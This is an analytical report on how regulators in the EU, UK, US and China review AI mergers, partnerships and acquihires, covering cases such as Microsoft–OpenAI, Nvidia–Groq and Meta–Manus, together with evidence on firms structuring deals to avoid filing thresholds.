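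*US FTC leaning on merger guidelines to assess AI deals* (Brown, 2026) reports that FTC lawyer Michael Franchak said the 2023 guidelines help the agency with AI mergers because the field is so volatile. The guidelines' general explanations of how a merger can do harm probably help more than the thresholds. A company can learn from these explanations what officials will ask about, but they are a much weaker guide to what officials will decide.

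### The EU's longer list

The EU has been replacing its merger guidelines of 2004 and 2008. The Commission published a draft on 30 April and described its aim as a "comprehensive, predictable, and lasting framework" (European Commission, 2026). Comprehensiveness and predictability can conflict, and much of the argument since then has been about which the draft achieves.

Some parts of the draft should make decisions easier to predict. According to Mondaq's *A New Playbook for M&A in the EU*, the draft includes a 25% market-share threshold as a safe harbour for mergers between competitors. An "innovation shield" would give acquisitions of startups and small innovative companies a clearer route to approval.

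The rest of the draft gives officials many factors to weigh. It sets out eight ways in which a merger can harm competition, and invites companies to present a "theory of benefit" covering innovation, scale, resilience (keeping supplies going through a crisis) and sustainability. It also discusses defence readiness and media plurality.

ICLE complained that as the list of relevant factors grows, companies can predict the results of fewer deals. To see why, suppose that nine deals in ten look acceptable on any one aim, and that the aims are unrelated. A single published aim would settle every case, but five unranked aims would all give the same result in only about 59% of cases (0.9⁵ + 0.1⁵). In the other 41%, officials would have to decide which aims matter more, and companies couldn't predict that decision from the published criteria. Real aims overlap, so the true share would be lower than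 41%, but it would grow with each aim added. Publishing an order of priority would remove much of this uncertainty.

The guidelines would also bind officials rather loosely. ERT (2026), a group that represents large European companies, reproduced the opening of the draft with its suggested edits. Under that text, the Commission may depart from the guidelines when necessary, for instance because of new business models, but must justify any departure. Partnerships between cloud companies and AI developers would be an obvious candidate for such a departure.

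A court ruling in September 2026 suggests that judges will let the Commission depart from its published guidelines. The Commission had blocked the travel company Booking, which had 60–70% of online hotel agency services, from buying the flight agency eTraveli. Booking objected that the Commission's reasoning departed from its 2008 guidelines. The EU's General Court held that the guidelines are a general framework and do not limit the Commission's discretion, according to Mondaq's *Booking/Etraveli*. The judges upheld the ban even though they found material errors in the Commission's estimate of how much market share Booking would gain. They also accepted that a gain of less than 1% could be enough to justify a ban if other evidence showed that the deal would entrench a dominant company, as National Law Review reports. Booking is considering an appeal.

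Companies also had to deal with two sets of guidance at once. *The proposed refresh of EU merger control* (Meyring, Hoolihan et al., 2026) reports that the competition commissioner, Teresa Ribera, made clear that officials were already applying the new approach to live cases. The old guidelines had not been replaced, and the new ones could still change. *'Resilience,' Scale Up For Changes In EU Merger Overhaul* (Koenig, 2026) reports that in September a senior official promised to make the final text clearer, including on how environmental resilience could help a deal win approval.

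The Commission was due to adopt the final guidelines in December 2026. Bernd Meyring of the law firm Linklaters expected them to give officials considerably more discretion over where to allow large European companies to emerge, according to The Business Times' *Europe rewrites merger playbook in bid to rival US, China*. Meyring added that judges have very limited control over how officials weigh a merger's benefits against its harms. Marta Sendrowicz of A&O Shearman was more worried about lawsuits and called the risk of judicial review "absolutely substantial". Both could be right, since a company may well sue even if it is unlikely to win.

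### Are the new aims really new?

Defenders of the draft can reply that innovation and resilience already affect competition, so naming them adds information without adding grounds for review. British officials made a similar argument about Pfizer's 2014 bid for AstraZeneca. When some people wanted to add research and development to the public-interest grounds, officials said the CMA could already consider effects on research when assessing competition. Its predecessors had done so in earlier cases.

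This reply is convincing for innovation but less so for resilience. AI developers compete largely by releasing better models, so a merger that made two of them less eager to do so would hurt their customers. Suppliers can also compete on reliability, since a hospital might pay more for an AI service that keeps running when one data centre fails. But a government that wants its country to depend less on foreign chips is seeking a benefit for people who may never buy anything from the merging companies. ICLE accepts that such aims can count when companies in the market compete on them, which seems a reasonable limit.

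The EU keeps part of that limit, since merging companies must still show that the benefits reach the customers the deal would otherwise harm. In the Booking case, claimed benefits for people buying flights could not make up for harm to people booking hotels, because the two groups were not substantially the same. If officials apply this requirement strictly, the longer list will change fewer decisions than its critics fear.

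Even so, an aim that belongs in a competition test can still make the result hard to predict. Companies often argue that a merger will help them invest more in research. *Too lenient EU merger control has led to less innovation* (Barbini and Renié, 2026), written for the European consumer organisation BEUC, argues that mergers have on average reduced innovation and raised the margin between prices and costs. An official who accepts that innovation matters may still have to choose between these views in a particular case. Tommaso Valletti, formerly the Commission's chief competition economist, predicted in The Business Times that consultants would overwhelm officials with submissions about benefits.

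Britain has tried something narrower. In June 2026 the CMA consulted on its *Draft revised guidance on our approach to assessing merger efficiencies* (2026), part of a programme whose four aims include predictability. The draft covers only when a merger makes the companies stronger competitors. According to Paul, Weiss' *UK CMA Consults on More Welcoming Approach to Merger Efficiencies* (2026), this could happen because the merged company has lower costs, or more reason to cut prices or innovate. The law firm thought companies would still face a high bar.

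The CMA published the ten-page final version in September. It mostly explains how companies can prove a benefit that officials already recognised, so it should add some predictability without giving officials more aims to choose between. Companies planning large AI deals may gain less from it than others, because they would have to show how a merger will affect models that nobody has built yet.

The British government also plans to change who makes the decisions. It confirmed in May 2026 that it would replace the CMA's independent panels with committees of the CMA's board, made up of executives, non-executives and independent experts, according to the Global Legal Post. It also intends to use closed lists of criteria to determine when the CMA can review a deal. Companies may therefore find it easier to tell whether the CMA can open a case, but they will have no past decisions by the new committees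 to help them predict the outcome.

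## Do firms design AI deals to avoid published tests?

The most serious practical objection to published criteria is that a company that knows exactly where government review begins can arrange its deal to stop just short of that point. British officials use a flexible test of influence to decide whether they can review a partnership, while American companies apply precise rules about voting shares, assets and prices to decide whether to file. If precise rules were the main problem, Britain should have found AI partnerships much easier to review than the United States did.

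### Britain's inquiry into Microsoft and OpenAI

Material influence is the lowest of three levels of control in British merger law. A company with de facto control can determine another company's policy without holding a majority of votes, and one with legal control usually has the majority. The CMA can review a deal when a buyer reaches one of these levels or moves to a higher one, provided the target's British turnover or the companies' combined share of supply is large enough.

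Microsoft first invested in OpenAI in July 2019, paying $1 billion. According to the CMA's *Microsoft Corporation's partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025), Microsoft gained material influence over OpenAI then. The CMA did not investigate at the time because OpenAI was not yet selling anything in Britain. Officials have four months to order an in-depth review of a completed deal, counted from completion or from when the material facts emerge, whichever is later. That period ended long before ChatGPT made OpenAI important.

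In February 2023 Microsoft sent the CMA a briefing note about its new agreement with OpenAI, under which it had invested another $10 billion. The CMA again decided not to investigate, this time because the new agreement did not seem to have changed Microsoft's level of influence.

OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023. Microsoft hired him and offered jobs to any OpenAI staff who wanted to follow, but OpenAI reinstated him four days after the dismissal. The CMA then took a different view of Microsoft's position, thinking that its influence over OpenAI might have risen to de facto control, and opened its investigation on 8 December.

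Microsoft acknowledged during the investigation that it had held material influence since 2019, while OpenAI at first denied that Microsoft had any. The admission did Microsoft little harm, because the CMA could no longer review influence acquired in 2019 and had to look for the higher level of control instead.

The officials examined three possible sources of control, starting with money and governance. Microsoft was OpenAI's largest investor, with more than $13 billion, but it had few formal rights. Its earlier contracts had let it appoint a director to the nonprofit's board, but it never did, and the 2023 contracts dropped that right. Internal documents showed that Microsoft still used its position as the largest funder to influence OpenAI considerably.

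The CMA concluded that Microsoft had been "an influential actor, rather than a driver" in Altman's return. OpenAI's board had given Microsoft less than an hour's notice of the dismissal. Altman might not have come back without Microsoft's support, but most of the company's staff had also threatened to resign. Microsoft's influence seemed to weaken in 2024, when it gave up its observer's seat and OpenAI raised $6.6 billion, much of it from other investors.

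Microsoft had more influence over OpenAI through computing power, which it had supplied exclusively for years. The evidence suggested that Microsoft could use this position to put significant pressure on OpenAI.

The third source was intellectual property. Microsoft had an exclusive licence to most of OpenAI's technology, though OpenAI kept the right to use it. In early 2023 OpenAI discussed working with a company whose software competed with a Microsoft product, and the collaboration did not go ahead. But OpenAI later made a deal with Apple and launched a version of ChatGPT aimed at Microsoft's business customers.

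The CMA decided that Microsoft had a high degree of material influence over OpenAI's policy but could not dictate it. The CMA therefore had no power to review the partnership and reached no view on whether it harmed competition.

### Contracts that changed during the inquiry

In January 2025, six weeks before the decision, the two companies rewrote an important part of their contract. Microsoft gave up its exclusive right to supply OpenAI's new computing capacity and took a right of first refusal instead. If Microsoft could not meet OpenAI's needs, OpenAI could buy elsewhere, except for the computing power behind the service that lets other companies build on OpenAI's models. Microsoft also allowed OpenAI to build extra capacity with other suppliers, which made the Stargate data-centre project possible.

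These changes affected the result because the CMA judged the partnership as it stood when it made its decision. It gave particular weight to OpenAI's reduced dependence on Microsoft for computing power. A decision in December 2024 would have had to be based on the old terms, and the CMA might have reached the opposite conclusion.

The evidence doesn't establish that the companies redesigned this deal to escape review. OpenAI's need for computing power had grown rapidly, so it had a good commercial reason to want more suppliers. Microsoft may also have agreed more readily because an investigation was under way, but outsiders can't tell how much that influenced its decision.

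If the inquiry did encourage looser terms, it helped competition a little without a formal order. But Microsoft promised the CMA nothing in return for the decision, so the companies could have tightened the terms again later. The CMA could then have acted on a new move to de facto control, but only if it noticed the change.

The inquiry took almost 15 months, although phase 1 has a limit of 40 working days. The CMA (2025) did not formally launch the inquiry until 4 March 2025 and gave its decision the next day. Nearly all the work came before the 40-day period began, so the published limit hardly protected the companies.

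The CMA said the inquiry was complex partly because there is no "bright line" between material influence and de facto control. Officials must consider the whole relationship, including how the companies behave in practice. This makes it harder for a company to write a contract that is certain to avoid review, but also makes the officials' conclusion hard to check. The CMA removed many details from the published decision at the companies' request. Another cloud company can learn from the decision that computing contracts matter, but not how much pressure Microsoft applied or how close it came to control.

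Outsiders could therefore suspect other reasons for the decision. Rosa Curling of the campaign group Foxglove said that big technology companies had persuaded the prime minister to "defang" the CMA, according to TechRadar's *UK regulator clears Microsoft’s $13bn deal with OpenAI after lengthy delay*. The CMA's reasoning does not depend on the government's growth policy, and the contract did change. Still, a test with a clearer boundary would have made the accusation easier to confirm or dismiss.

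A cruder rule would have allowed an earlier competition review. Suppose British law had required companies to report any investment of more than £500 million in an AI developer, regardless of how much influence it gave them, and had treated each new investment as a new deal. Microsoft would have had to report its $10 billion investment in January 2023, and officials could have begun by assessing its effect on competition. Microsoft could have tried to avoid this rule by splitting the money into smaller payments or paying in computing credits, so the rule would have had to count the total of cash and credits over a year or two.

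### The other British cases

The CMA reached decisions on five AI deals between May 2024 and March 2025.

| Deal | Decision | Could the CMA review it? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and Mistral AI | May 2024 | No | Microsoft had not gained material influence over Mistral |
| Microsoft and Inflection | September 2024 | Yes, and it cleared the deal | The team and its know-how counted as a business, but the deal was unlikely to harm competition |
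| Amazon and Anthropic | September 2024 | No | Anthropic's British turnover and the companies' combined share of supply were too low |
| Google and Anthropic | November 2024 | No | Google had not gained material influence over Anthropic |
| Microsoft and OpenAI | March 2025 | No | Microsoft's material influence dated from 2019, and it did not have de facto control |

None of the four partnerships qualified for review under the flexible test. The decisions weren't necessarily wrong. Microsoft's investment in Mistral, for example, was tiny, and a good test should exclude such a deal. But the cases offer little evidence that a broad definition of influence is enough to bring AI partnerships under review.

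The CMA never had to decide whether Amazon had material influence over Anthropic, because Anthropic was too small in Britain. Anthropic has grown enormously since then. If the CMA looks at the partnership again, it may have to establish whether and when Amazon gained material influence. An early date could put the partnership outside the CMA's jurisdiction, as it did in the OpenAI case.

Britain did better with Inflection, where the CMA treated Microsoft's hiring and licence together as the acquisition of a business. According to Chambers' *Merger Control 2026* (2026), the CMA has confirmed that hiring a team can fall under merger control. Brazil's CADE later reached a similar view of the same deal. The British definition worked because it covers the transfer of a business's activities, whatever its legal form.

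### A reform that has stalled

The British government proposed in January 2026 to make the test of influence more definite. In the UK government's *Refining our competition regime*, it suggested a closed list of factors that the CMA could consider:

- shares or votes, with 15% as an example of a sufficient holding, or a smaller holding combined with other factors
- rights to sit on the board or appoint members
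- special votes or vetoes over strategic decisions
- access to confidential strategic information
- commercial, financial or consultancy arrangements.

In the same consultation, the government proposed limiting how officials measure the companies' share of supply. At present they may use value, cost, price, quantity, capacity, number of workers or "some other criterion, of whatever nature". It wanted to delete the last option. Companies would then have argued about, for instance, whether the number of people using a free chatbot counts as a quantity. Ministers would have kept the power to amend both lists.

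The CMA supported the lists and wanted no further factors added. Some law firms wanted more. Linklaters thought the lists were much more modest than the clear thresholds other countries use, and Cleary Gottlieb argued that they did not go far enough.

The list of influence factors would probably have changed nothing in the OpenAI case. Board rights were already on it, and the item on commercial and financial arrangements would have covered the computing contract, the licence and the investment. A closed list settles which facts count, but the OpenAI inquiry was difficult because officials had to decide how much influence those facts amounted to.

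The reform now looks unlikely to happen soon. Travers Smith's *UK Competition Reform Not A Priority For Burnham* (2026) reports that new prime minister Andy Burnham's government appears to have shelved the bill containing it. The bill would also replace the CMA's independent panels. Officially, the government is still analysing responses to the consultation.

Travers Smith expects the CMA to be a little more cautious about using unusual measures of supply, even without a change in the law. Solicitors Journal's *Merger reform signals procedural shift, not enforcement retreat* describes the reform as unlikely to make the CMA less willing to intervene in deals centred on Britain that raise real competition concerns. Davis Polk, another law firm, notes that the CMA still considers more than 1,000 deals a year when deciding what to investigate.

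Companies are also asking the CMA about deals more often. They sent it 217 briefing papers in 2025/26, up from 39 in 2017/18, according to Mondaq. A briefing paper is an inexpensive way to find out whether officials are interested in a deal. It can make up for some of the uncertainty in the test for companies that want to follow the rules, but it does little about companies that prefer not to ask.

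### How American rules treat licences and hiring

In the United States, companies have to report a large enough purchase of voting shares or assets before completing it. An exclusive licence to a patent can count as buying an asset, but a non-exclusive one normally doesn't. Hiring people doesn't require a filing either, since a company doesn't own its employees. A buyer can therefore take a non-exclusive licence to a startup's technology and hire most of the people who understand it, without making a purchase that the rules clearly cover.

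Non-voting shares are another gap, because companies generally don't have to report buying them, even when the buyer is a strategic business partner, as with investments in Anthropic. But founders have other reasons to sell non-voting shares, such as keeping control of their company, so such sales alone are weak evidence of avoidance.

The filing rules do let officials disregard a structure that companies chose in order to avoid filing, and apply the rules to the substance of the deal instead. This puts a flexible standard inside a set of precise rules. But officials have to show why the companies chose the structure, and a buyer can usually point to commercial reasons. An acquihire, for example, is quick, leaves most of the startup's debts and customer contracts behind, and spares the buyer from running products it doesn't want.

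### Nvidia and Groq

Nvidia's deal with Groq, announced on 24 December 2025, is the largest test of these rules so far. Groq designed chips that it claimed could run some AI models faster and more efficiently than Nvidia's. Nvidia took a non-exclusive licence to the technology and hired Groq's founder, Jonathan Ross, and other executives. The price was about $20 billion, with $17 billion for the licence and $3 billion in Nvidia shares for people who moved. According to a lawsuit described in Antena 3's *Nvidia, în centrul unui proces după acordul de 20 de miliarde*, Nvidia hired almost all of Groq's engineers, up to 200 people.

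Nvidia's accounts make the deal look a lot like an acquisition. Nvidia valued what it received for the licence fee at $16.9 billion, according to Tom's Hardware's *Former Groq engineers sue board over $20 billion Nvidia deal*. It assigned $2.5 billion of this to the technology and the other $14.4 billion, about 85%, to goodwill, which it attributed mainly to the workforce and the future development of the technology. Under American accounting rules, a company records goodwill only when it acquires a business.

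An accounting rule does not determine what merger law covers, and according to the same accounts, Nvidia bought no shares, existing products or customer contracts. But judging by the figures, Nvidia seems to have valued the people much more than the licence to what they had already designed.

Groq has survived as a company that runs 13 data centres and sells computing power to AI companies. Investors valued it at $3.5 billion in August 2026, about half its value before the deal. But it has reportedly stopped designing chips and plans to install Nvidia machines based on the technology it licensed to Nvidia, so a potential rival to Nvidia has in effect become its customer. If Nvidia had bought Groq in the ordinary way, officials could have asked beforehand whether this change would harm customers.

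Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, said in January 2026 that the agency had begun to examine whether companies structured such deals to avoid review, but he rejected a one-size-fits-all rule for them. Caution is sensible because a rule covering every group hire could make it harder for engineers to change jobs. But without a rule, future buyers have little guidance beyond the outcomes of individual investigations, which are often secret.

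In March, Democratic senators Elizabeth Warren and Richard Blumenthal wrote to Nvidia that its deal with Groq appeared designed "to evade scrutiny by antitrust regulators", according to Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia’s $20 Billion Groq Deal Queried by Warren, Blumenthal* (2026).

The Justice Department had already opened an inquiry shortly after the deal was announced, but this became public only in September. According to The Indian Express' *US regulators are investigating Nvidia's licensing deal with Groq*, the department has sent Nvidia a formal demand for information and is looking at whether the company tried to avoid scrutiny. People familiar with the inquiry said the department might fine Nvidia but would probably not undo the deal, and might still find no wrongdoing. An Nvidia spokesperson called the deal "a prime example of the American system working as designed".

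The fine for failing to file might not deter firms. In 2025 the maximum was $53,088 a day, or about $19.4 million for a full year, which is 0.1% of the $17 billion licence fee. A buyer who expected review to delay a deal by several months might think the fine worth paying.

In October two former Groq engineers who had owned shares in the company sued its former directors in Delaware. They allege that shareholders had no vote on the deal and that the board did not try to get the best price (Rutz, 2026, *Groq Investors Sue Over Nvidia's $20B 'Reverse Acqui-Hire'*). Groq calls the suit meritless. The case concerns shareholders' rights, so a victory for the engineers would not settle whether Nvidia should have filed. But it could make acquihires less attractive if future boards had to hold a shareholder vote, as they usually do before selling a company.

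Nvidia has since made an ordinary acquisition as well, agreeing in September 2026 to buy Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for developers, for almost $13 billion. The Justice Department is asking how the purchase would affect Nvidia's competitors, and Nvidia expects to complete it in the first half of 2027, according to Tom's Hardware's *Dept of Justice reportedly probes Nvidia over $13 billion Hugging Face*. In the Groq deal, which was larger, Nvidia got the engineers before officials had any answers. An acquihire can therefore give a buyer what it wants sooner, but the comparison doesn't show that Nvidia chose one for that reason.

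### Two studies of American thresholds

Economists have better evidence of avoidance from ordinary mergers, because they can compare thousands of deals on either side of a threshold. *Stealth Consolidation* (Wollmann, 2019) found that notifications fell by about 70% after the main American filing threshold rose from $15 million to $50 million in February 2001.

Wollmann compared mergers that the threshold change had exempted with larger ones that companies still had to report. The larger deals show what would probably have happened without the change. For example, if mergers between competitors had risen by 10% among the larger deals and 30% among the newly exempt ones, Wollmann would attribute only the difference of 20 percentage points to the change.

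Investigations of the newly exempt deals fell almost to zero, while mergers between competitors in that group rose sharply. Some companies probably went ahead with mergers they would have abandoned if officials had been likely to hear about them, and they did not have to disguise anything to do so.

In *Stealth Acquisitions and Product Market Competition*, Kepler, Naiker and Stewart (2023) tested whether companies deliberately design deals to avoid a filing. If companies ignored the filing threshold when setting a price, the number of deals should change smoothly around it. Instead, there were about 40% more deals than expected just below the threshold. The contracts for these deals also tended to give the companies more freedom to set a low official price.

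If 100 deals would normally fall just below the threshold, the study's 40% estimate implies 140. The 40 extra deals, about 29% of the total (40 ÷ 140), are unexplained, and the other 71% would have been there anyway. An official who treated every deal just under the threshold as an attempt at avoidance would therefore be wrong most of the time.

After these deals, the buyers' share values, profit margins and prices went up, and so did those of their competitors. The competitors' gains suggest that the deals weakened competition, which would help rivals as well as the buyer. A merger that only made the buyer more efficient should usually hurt its rivals.

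The two studies are strong evidence that companies respond to published thresholds, but they are less informative about how often companies design AI deals to avoid review. Nvidia's licence fee was about 127 times the current main threshold of $133.9 million, so no plausible adjustment to the price would have brought it below. The deal fell outside ordinary review because it was a licence and a group hire rather than a purchase, and neither study measured how often buyers choose that form. The findings apply more directly to small AI startups, whose prices can easily fall near the threshold.

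### Avoiding a filing is not avoiding the law

A company that avoids a filing still has to obey merger law. American agencies can investigate an unreported deal and ask a court to undo it, as the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) pointed out about acquihires, and they have occasionally done so.

In 2012 Bazaarvoice, which ran customer-review software for online shops, bought its closest rival, PowerReviews, for about $168 million. The companies did not have to report the deal. The Justice Department sued anyway, won in January 2014, and made Bazaarvoice sell PowerReviews, which fetched about $30 million.

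That case is a warning to companies, but it also shows why officials prefer to act early. The two businesses had been combined for a year and a half when the court ruled, and the one Bazaarvoice sold was worth much less than the one it had bought. An acquihire is even harder to reverse, because a court can't order 200 engineers to return to their old employer the way it can order a company to sell software.

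American officials could investigate unreported deals throughout the periods that both studies covered. Companies still bunched their deals just below the threshold, and investigations of the newly exempt mergers fell almost to zero. A broad power to intervene did not make up for the loss of routine information about which deals were happening. The studies therefore don't straightforwardly support open-ended discretion, because the avoidance took place under a system that combined a published threshold with considerable discretion.

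### Can better drafting close the gaps?

The gaps in the AI cases are fairly specific, and drafters could close several of them. American rules could treat a licence and a group hire as one deal. For instance, they could require a filing when a company hires any of another company's senior executives and pays that company, its owners and its departing staff more than $133.9 million in total within a year.

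This rule would cover both the Groq deal and Google's $2.4 billion deal with Windsurf. A rule that applied only when the buyer hired more than half of the staff might miss Windsurf, because Google hired only its leaders and some of its researchers. It would also give later buyers a reason to hire only 49% of the staff.

The payment rule would cover some harmless deals. For example, a drug company that paid $200 million for a licence and hired the inventor's chief scientist would have to file. This is tolerable because filing usually means some paperwork and a 30-day wait, and officials let most deals through. Broad criteria do much less harm when they determine only which deals companies must report than when they determine which deals are illegal.

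Buyers would look for gaps in this rule as well. They might hire the executives 13 months after buying the licence, or pay through a contract for computing power. The existing safeguard against avoidance would help in these cases, and buyers could predict its use more easily if officials published anonymised examples of structures they had rejected. Larger penalties would also help. If the maximum fine had been 5% of the price, Nvidia would have risked a fine of up to $850 million on the licence fee, and its lawyers would have had a strong reason to ask the FTC before signing.

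Britain has the opposite drafting problem. Its definition of a business is broad enough to cover acquihires, but under its test of influence, officials can still be arguing about levels of control when the time limit for reviewing an earlier deal runs out. In the OpenAI case, treating each large new investment or exclusive computing contract as a new deal would have helped more than adding another factor to the test.

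On balance, the evidence favours better-drafted filing criteria over more grounds for blocking deals. None of the avoidance in these cases depended on a narrow competition test, since officials never reached that test with OpenAI and could have applied it to Groq. Some discretion over coverage is still worth keeping, because companies will find structures that the drafters missed. But officials will use that discretion well only if they learn about those structures in time, as they used to through compulsory notification.

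## What discretion costs in practice

Investment screening is a good place to study the costs of discretion, because British and American officials can block a deal on security grounds that are not on any published list. Some of these costs appear in official statistics, which show how many deals officials delay, change or stop. But economists have to estimate how many investors never made an offer because they feared a review.

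### Britain's steady call-in rate

British officials reviewed 1,220 notifications in the year to March 2026 and called in 4.4% of them, about 54, for a detailed review. They also called in six deals that nobody had notified. These figures come from the government's annual report, which the law firm Bristows summarises. Travers Smith's *NSI Act Annual Report 2026* (2026) counts 44 deals that the government cleared after calling them in and nine final orders, which impose conditions on a deal or ban it. The only ban stopped a joint venture that might have passed graphene technology with military uses to a Chinese company.

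Nine orders equal about 0.7% of the 1,220 notifications reviewed. The rate is approximate because some orders may concern deals from the previous year or deals that nobody notified.

The table adds the two earlier years. The call-in rates come from *Under Burnham, Investment Screening Remains Hard to Predict*, a commentary by the defence think tank RUSI, and the counts of orders come from Paul, Weiss' *UK National Security and Investment Act* (2026).

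| | 2023–24 | 2024–25 | 2025–26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notifications reviewed | 847 | 1,079 | 1,220 |
| Share called in | 4.4% | 4.5% | 4.4% |
| Final orders | 5 | 17 | 9 |
| Orders as a share of notifications reviewed | 0.6% | 1.6% | 0.7% |
| Bans | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The call-in rate hardly changed, but the number of orders more than tripled in one year and then almost halved. Defence and military technology accounted for the largest share of orders in 2024–25, but in 2025–26, five of the nine orders concerned advanced materials and three concerned data infrastructure.

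The overall call-in rate can be steady even when the outcome of a particular AI deal is very uncertain. Suppose that 60 of the 1,220 notifications concern advanced AI, and that officials call in 30 of those and 24 of the other 1,160, for the same total of 54. An investor in an AI developer then has an even chance of a detailed review, while other investors have about a 2% chance. If officials worried more about robotics the next year and less about AI, the odds for investors in each field could change a great deal without affecting the overall rate.

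The rate also changes less from year to year than one might expect, since chance alone would typically shift it by about half a percentage point. Officials may be selecting a similar share of each year's filings, perhaps because that is as many as their staff can handle, but three years are too few to tell. If they are, a company's chance of a call-in depends partly on the other filings that year.

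Past cases give companies some help. RUSI commentator Dan Spacie finds the same three worries behind most interventions: disruption of critical infrastructure, damage to British defence and intelligence, and transfers of technology to a possible adversary. But some orders go further, such as the government's 2025 requirement that the buyer of Oxford Nanoscience keep making and supplying its products from the UK. Spacie also expects the list of capabilities that Britain wants to control to change with its politics, and lawyers can't look up those changes in advance.

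Companies also learn very little from the deals that ministers call in and then clear, because the government has to publish information about an individual deal only if it makes a final order, according to a UK government (2022) page listing the orders. The 44 cleared deals would probably be the most useful precedents for the next investor, because they would show what officials examined closely and accepted.

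For most companies, the main drawback is delay. Paul, Weiss estimates that a straightforward deal now takes about two months to clear. Officials take an average of 11 working days to accept a filing as complete, nearly three times as long as in 2022, and then use 29 of the 30 working days allowed for the first review. A deal called in for further review takes around four months. That wait is a nuisance for a large company, but it could put a start-up that is short of money out of business.

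Goodwin's *UK National Security and Investment Regime* (2026) lists narrower compulsory filing rules for AI among the proposed reforms. If the government makes this change, future statistics will cover fewer AI deals.

### American and European figures

In 2025, CFIUS handled 207 full notices and 140 declarations, which are short filings that officials assess within 30 days. It cleared 92 of the declarations and asked for a full notice for 36 others. Of the full notices, 114 went on to a second-stage investigation.

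CFIUS cleared 15 notices after the companies agreed to conditions. In another seven cases the companies abandoned their deals, either because officials could find no conditions that would remove the risk or because the companies refused the conditions offered. With the president's two bans, that makes 24 cases, or about 12% of notices and 7% of all filings.

The share of notices withdrawn and refiled rose from 18% in 2023 to 25% in 2025, according to Clifford Chance (2026). Most withdrawals came after officials told the companies that their deal posed a security risk, and the companies wanted more time to consider the proposed terms. Chinese investors seem to refile unusually often. They filed 33 notices, more than investors from any other country, but were not among the top three when CFIUS counted each deal only once.

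Governments can also force a sale years after a deal closes. Five years after the Chinese group Suirui bought the technology company Jupiter, the US government ordered Suirui to sell it. The Justice Department is now suing Suirui for allegedly missing the deadline. A&O Shearman's *Navigating In The Dark* (2026) describes this as the first such lawsuit.

The next table compares how often officials do something other than simply clear a deal.

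| System | What the figure counts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| UK, 2025–26 | Final orders, as a share of notifications reviewed | 0.7% |
| US, 2025 | Conditions, bans and deals abandoned over security, as a share of all filings | 7% |
| EU countries, 2024 | Decisions other than clearance without conditions | 14% |

Britain makes domestic buyers file as well as foreign ones, so officials see many harmless deals. American filing is mostly voluntary, which leaves CFIUS with a riskier selection. The tenfold difference therefore does not mean that Britain is ten times as lenient as the United States. A&O Shearman found that half of the countries it compared cleared more than 98% of deals without conditions, and most of the others intervened in fewer than 10%.

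### Meta and Manus

The Chinese government's order to undo Meta's purchase of Manus shows how much harm an unexpected decision can do to an AI deal. It is an extreme case because Chinese officials face fewer outside checks than British or American ones.

Manus is an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks such as market research and coding on its own. The Chinese start-up Butterfly Effect launched it in March 2025. The start-up's operating company was in Beijing, with a subsidiary in Wuhan, and the founders and investors owned it through companies in Hong Kong and the Cayman Islands.

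The American firm Benchmark led a $75 million investment in Manus in May 2025, according to China Money Network's *China Blocks Meta-Manus Deal Amid Tightened Investment Rules* (2026). In June, Manus decided to move its headquarters to Singapore. It then transferred its key people and technology out of China and left only minor business there, according to *The Compliance Of The Meta-Manus Transaction* (2026) by the Beijing law firm JT&N. Meta announced in late December that it was buying Manus for more than $2 billion.

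Chinese regulators began reviewing the deal in January 2026, and in March they barred two of Manus's founders from leaving the country. On 27 April the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), China's main economic planning agency, announced a ban on foreign investment in Manus and required the companies to cancel the purchase. By then the deal had closed and Meta had built the technology into some of its products, according to The Decoder's *China blocks Meta's $2 billion acquisition of AI startup Manus*.

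The NDRC gave very little explanation for its decision. *Meta Thought It Had a $2 Billion Deal for AI Startup Manus* (Small, 2026) describes the NDRC's statement as brief and reports that the statement followed an inquiry into export controls and technology transfer. Press reports describe the grounds as national security. None of the coverage mentions a published account of which technology worried officials or why conditions on the deal would not have been enough.

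JT&N has made a legal argument on the government's behalf. Chinese law allows a security review of any foreign investment that may affect national security, and officials look at the substance of a deal rather than its form, so they can treat the move to Singapore and the later sale as a single transaction. The argument is plausible, but JT&N published it a week after the order. A careful lawyer in December 2025 would have known that the power existed, but not whether officials would use it on a company that had already moved. Meta has said that the deal "complied fully with applicable law".

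Accounts conflict even on where Manus's staff were. JT&N writes that the key staff had moved abroad, while IBTimes UK's *How China Stopped Meta's $2B+ Manus AI Deal* reports that the development teams were still in Beijing and Wuhan when Meta bought the company. If officials had published their findings, founders planning a similar move would know whether moving the engineers too would have made a difference.

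Manus announced on 11 August that it would become independent again. It told some users that it would delete everything they had created with the service since 29 December and gave them until 23 August to make copies, according to *Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal* (2026). Manus attributed the deletion to "regulatory requirements in specific parts of the world" without naming them.

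The order alarmed other founders and investors. Duncan Clark, who chairs the consultancy BDA China, said founders would now know that "if you start in China, you stay in China". The government may have wanted this. A person briefed on its thinking told the Financial Times that the order was meant to stop similar deals and to gain leverage before a summit between Presidents Xi and Trump. That is one anonymous account, but the NDRC's silence makes it hard to rule out.

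The American government had doubts about Manus too, since the Treasury had looked into Benchmark's investment in the company. Moving away from China can therefore satisfy one government and offend another.

### Does screening reduce investment?

The best American evidence concerns a 2018 law that let CFIUS review small stakes, including venture capital (investment in young companies by firms that hope to sell their shares later at a profit). Paine, Townsend and Xu (2025) review the research in *Should Governments Restrict Foreign Investments in Startups?* Much of it comes from a separate study by Paine, which compared start-ups in the targeted industries with start-ups in other industries, before and after the change.

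Chinese venture firms funded about 39% fewer start-ups in the targeted industries, relative to other industries. The total number of start-ups receiving venture funding in the targeted industries fell by about 10%, even though Chinese investors had taken part in only about a tenth of funding rounds. If ten of every 100 start-ups had a Chinese backer, a 39% drop would remove about four of them. A 10% fall in the total means ten start-ups lost funding, so about six of them lost it although no Chinese investor would have backed them.

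This is partly because venture firms invest together. American firms that had invested alongside Chinese ones cut their investment in American start-ups by about 29% relative to their investment abroad. Start-ups that already had Chinese backers also found it harder to raise more money.

These figures measure the gap between two groups of industries. If some investors moved money from the targeted industries to the others, the gap would overstate the loss to the whole economy. The study also cannot isolate the effect of discretion, because the 2018 law made filing compulsory in 27 listed industries, and some of the damage may have come from that published criterion.

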